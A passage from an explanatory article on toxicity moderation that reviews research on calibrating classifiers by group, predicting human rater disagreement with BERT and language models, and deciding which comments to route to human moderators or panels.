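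The usual solution is to calibrate each group separately. The researchers did this for the two classes, setting one cut-off from toxic comments and another from non-toxic ones. A new comment's true class isn't needed, because the program tests the label "toxic" against the first cut-off and "not toxic" against the second, and keeps any label that passes.

Disagreement levels are harder to handle, because the level isn't one of the answers being tested and nobody knows it for a new comment. A builder could group comments by predicted level. Coverage then holds for the comments that the model predicts to be contested, but a contested comment that the model predicts to be clear gets the clear group's cut-off and may still not be sent to a person.

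Another option is to apply the most cautious cut-off to every comment. Suppose an overall cut-off of 0.6 sends comments with a toxicity probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to review, and the contested group needs a cut-off of 0.8. Using 0.8 for every comment protects the contested group, but moderators then have to review everything between 0.2 and 0.8. Whichever option the builder chooses, they can easily check it by computing coverage for each true disagreement level, because the test comments have votes.

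The guarantee also applies to the majority label, which may be close to arbitrary. A builder could instead calibrate against individual votes, so that the prediction set contains a randomly chosen rater's answer 90% of the time. Lai and colleagues compute conformal scores for each combination of model, rater and comment, but they use the scores to study where models disagree with particular raters.

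### Can anyone predict disagreement from the text?

Sending contested comments to people works only if the system can recognise them. In an early attempt, Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT to separate ambiguous tweets from unambiguous ones, and to sort tweets into offensive, not offensive and ambiguous. They report that it performed poorly on both tasks but give no figures. The best encoder on the Arabic sexism comments in MuDAS also ranked contested comments only moderately well.

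*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name for Reddit's volunteer moderators. The tool predicts how each moderator would rule on a comment and recommends a panel when the moderators are likely to disagree. The researchers first tested the model on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five toxicity ratings. They trained BERT to predict individual ratings, adding a marker at the start of each comment to identify the rater. To score a new comment, they predicted the ratings of 100 random raters and calculated how often two of them would disagree.

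The model was 70% accurate at separating three-to-two votes from clearer ones, but always answering "clear" would be equally accurate, because 70% of the comments had clearer votes. The AUROC of 0.69 is a fairer summary, since always guessing the more common answer doesn't raise it. Of the comments that the model marked as contested, 55% had split three to two, compared with 30% overall. Adding the identities of the five raters to the model's input raised accuracy to 73% and the AUROC to 0.74. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on who votes. A website can know this in advance if the raters are its own moderators, but not if they are readers it doesn't know.

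A model can't do much better than this when each comment has only five votes. Even when people are evenly divided about a comment, five raters split three to two only 62.5% of the time. If the share of people who find a comment toxic were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, a program given the exact share for each comment would predict three-to-two votes with about 72% accuracy, compared with 67% for always answering "clear". Real comments aren't spread so evenly, but a low score for predicting disagreement may be due as much to the number of raters as to the model.

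Zhang and Çöltekin predicted the variance of ratings on three datasets, and their results fit this explanation. Correlations with the actual variance reached about 0.45 for hate speech, with about eleven raters per comment; 0.39 for offensive language, with about four; and 0.31 for toxicity, with five. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Their predictions also bunched in the middle of the scale. For comments with a true Opposition Index near 1, where raters had split between opposite ends of the rating scale, the models predicted about 0.4. The researchers suggest several reasons: such comments are rare in training, a few careless votes can make a comment look polarised, and ideology or personal experience may decide how people vote without being evident in the text. A high threshold on predicted disagreement may therefore miss the most divisive comments.

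People also find it hard to predict disagreement. In a second experiment, Koshy and colleagues asked 34 crowd workers to apply a rule against rudeness from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. The workers also guessed whether at least five of six other people would agree about each test comment, and earned a bonus for every correct guess. They were right 62% of the time, the same as the model. The published precision and recall imply that about 61% of comments reached that level of agreement, so always guessing that people would agree would have been right almost as often.

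That experiment also shows a way to start without several labels per comment. Each training comment had one label from one person, as in a typical moderation log, and the model learned about disagreement from how different people labelled similar comments. A model that predicts the disagreement score directly, like the one by Villate-Castillo and colleagues, needs several labels for every training comment.

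Simple features of a text don't provide an easy way to predict disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested six of them, including hedging language, and only length had a statistically significant association with human disagreement. People disagreed more about longer texts.

### Asking language models

A site without votes of its own can ask a language model to estimate how much people would disagree. Ni and colleagues compared two ways of getting this estimate in 120 matched settings. Asking directly for the proportion of raters who would say yes nearly always worked better than asking for a label ten times and counting the answers. Ordinary chat models did better when they reasoned step by step first, and including five example posts in the prompt usually helped on hate speech. Even so, the estimates for the most contested posts were far off, as described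 earlier.

Yadav tried asking several questions about each comment, using the commercial model whose confidence had been no help in finding contested comments. The model returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. Yadav also asked it whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, an attack on someone's identity, or sexually explicit, and averaged the entropy of the six answers. This average, which is high when several answers are close to 50%, identified the most contested quarter of the comments with an AUROC of 0.75.

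The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person gave an AUROC of only 0.52, although sarcastic comments are often contested. The method also failed on a separate hate-speech dataset, again with an AUROC of 0.52. It did not improve on purpose-built toxicity classifiers, whose ordinary confidence was already a better predictor, so a builder with a well-trained classifier should try using its confidence first.

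In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of one language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and justified its decision, and the researchers measured how similar the justifications were. They expected people to disagree most about a comment when the copies gave similar justifications but reached different decisions, since this might indicate a conflict of values rather than a misunderstanding.

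They tested this on 1,000 comments from the hate-speech dataset on which Yadav's method had failed. A score based on both decisions and justifications identified the most contested quarter with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the copies' votes alone and 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence. A small classifier trained on 200 comments with known disagreement reached 0.73. The method lost its advantage when all five prompts were identical, so the advantage came from giving the copies different priorities.

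The explanation in terms of values is less certain than the scores. Human disagreement averaged 0.81 where the copies gave similar reasons for different decisions, but it was nearly as high, at 0.73, where both reasons and decisions differed. When the copies agreed, people disagreed more if the reasons were similar (0.59) than if they were different (0.34), although similar reasons for the same decision should indicate a clear case. Only 41 comments were in that group. At least two of the five copies dissented on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending all of these to moderators would save a site little work. Wawer and Chudziak note that they haven't tested the method with professional moderators, and that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.

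These results come from different datasets with different definitions of "contested", so the scores in the table are only roughly comparable:

| Method | Counted as contested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Koshy and colleagues, forum rule | Fewer than five of six agree | 0.63 |
| Koshy and colleagues, toxicity, raters unknown | Three-to-two vote | 0.69 |
| Koshy and colleagues, toxicity, raters known | Three-to-two vote | 0.74 |
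| Wawer and Chudziak, five prompts | Most contested quarter | 0.72 |
| Yadav, six extra questions | Most contested quarter | 0.75 |

All of them beat chance and could help moderators decide what to look at first, but none is accurate enough for a site to assume that the remaining comments are clear.

### Which comments should people see?

Many sites send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with sending the comments whose scores are closest to 50%, where the model is least certain. They trained models on Wikipedia comments from Detox and applied them to Civil Comments, to imitate using a classifier on unfamiliar language. Choosing comments by uncertainty consistently gave better results than choosing them by toxicity score. They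 didn't vary the mix of training comments, so the study can't show whether the clear cases in Detox harmed the models.

Their measure makes the benefit of review easy to calculate. If a model has accuracy A, moderators review a share α of the comments, and the model was wrong on a share E of those, then

accuracy after review = A + αE.

With A = 0.90, α = 0.10 and E = 0.41, accuracy rises to 0.941. The formula assumes that moderators are always right, which Kivlichan and colleagues describe as a simplification. It is least realistic for contested comments. If moderators match the majority label on a share m of the comments they review, accuracy on those comments goes from 1 − E to m, and the formula becomes

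accuracy after review = A + α(E + m − 1).

Koshy and colleagues cite two audits in which moderators' new judgements differed from Reddit forums' original decisions in 26% and 28% of cases. If m is 0.73, review raises accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 4.1, and if m is below 0.59, review lowers it. A site may reasonably treat its moderators' decisions as correct by definition, whatever the original raters thought, but what happens to a comment will still depend on which moderator sees it.

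The most contested comments may also be the wrong ones to review if the aim is to avoid costly mistakes. In Yadav's example, leaving a comment up costs 5 times the share of people who find it toxic, removing it costs 1 times the share who don't, and asking a moderator costs 0.5:

| People who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Ask a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 17% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
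| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Asking a moderator saves the most when about 17% of people would call a comment toxic, the point at which leaving it up and removing it cost the same. At 50%, where disagreement is greatest, asking saves nothing because removing the comment costs the same as asking. In Yadav's data, choosing comments for review by the six-question measure of disagreement reduced costs hardly more than choosing at random. Choosing by the model's ordinary confidence did better, but by coincidence. When the model gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, only about 24% of people called it toxic, which is close to the share at which review saves the most. A builder with calibrated vote shares can instead estimate the cost of leaving each comment up and the cost of removing it, take the lower of the two, and send moderators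 the comments for which that figure is highest.

A site might still review evenly split comments because users may accept a contested removal more readily from a person who knows the forum than from a program. The costs above don't include this benefit. A site that values it should choose comments for review by predicted disagreement, even though that isn't the cheapest policy.

### When one moderator isn't enough

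Since moderators disagree too, a site could give contested comments to several of them. Koshy and colleagues simulated this with the votes in their datasets. One rater decided first. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers counted how often the outcome matched the majority of all the raters.

Selecting comments for panel review by predicted disagreement revealed more disagreements than selecting them at random, but it didn't make decisions more consistent with the majority. Extra votes help little where opinion is evenly divided, as the earlier table of accuracy ceilings implies. If moderators are split 60 to 40, going from one moderator to three raises agreement with the larger side by only five points.

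A better method was to call a panel when the first decision differed from the majority decision that the model predicted. On the toxicity data, panels for just over 30% of comments then achieved nearly the same consistency as panels for all of them. On the forum data, which had far fewer training examples, this required panels for about 60% of comments. The method also suits a site that wants people to make every decision, since the model is used only to suggest when to get a second opinion.

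Even 30% is a lot of extra work for volunteers. Before building the tool, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators, and five raised concerns about workload. Some worried about delays, and one said that if a decision takes three days, people have already moved on from the post. Several still liked the idea of a panel as a safety net for new moderators. Six moderators later tried the tool in a simulation with a queue of real comments. Five considered calling a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own decision, but only two did so because the model predicted a split. Half said the predictions didn't sway their view of whether to remove a comment, although people can be poor judges of what influences them.
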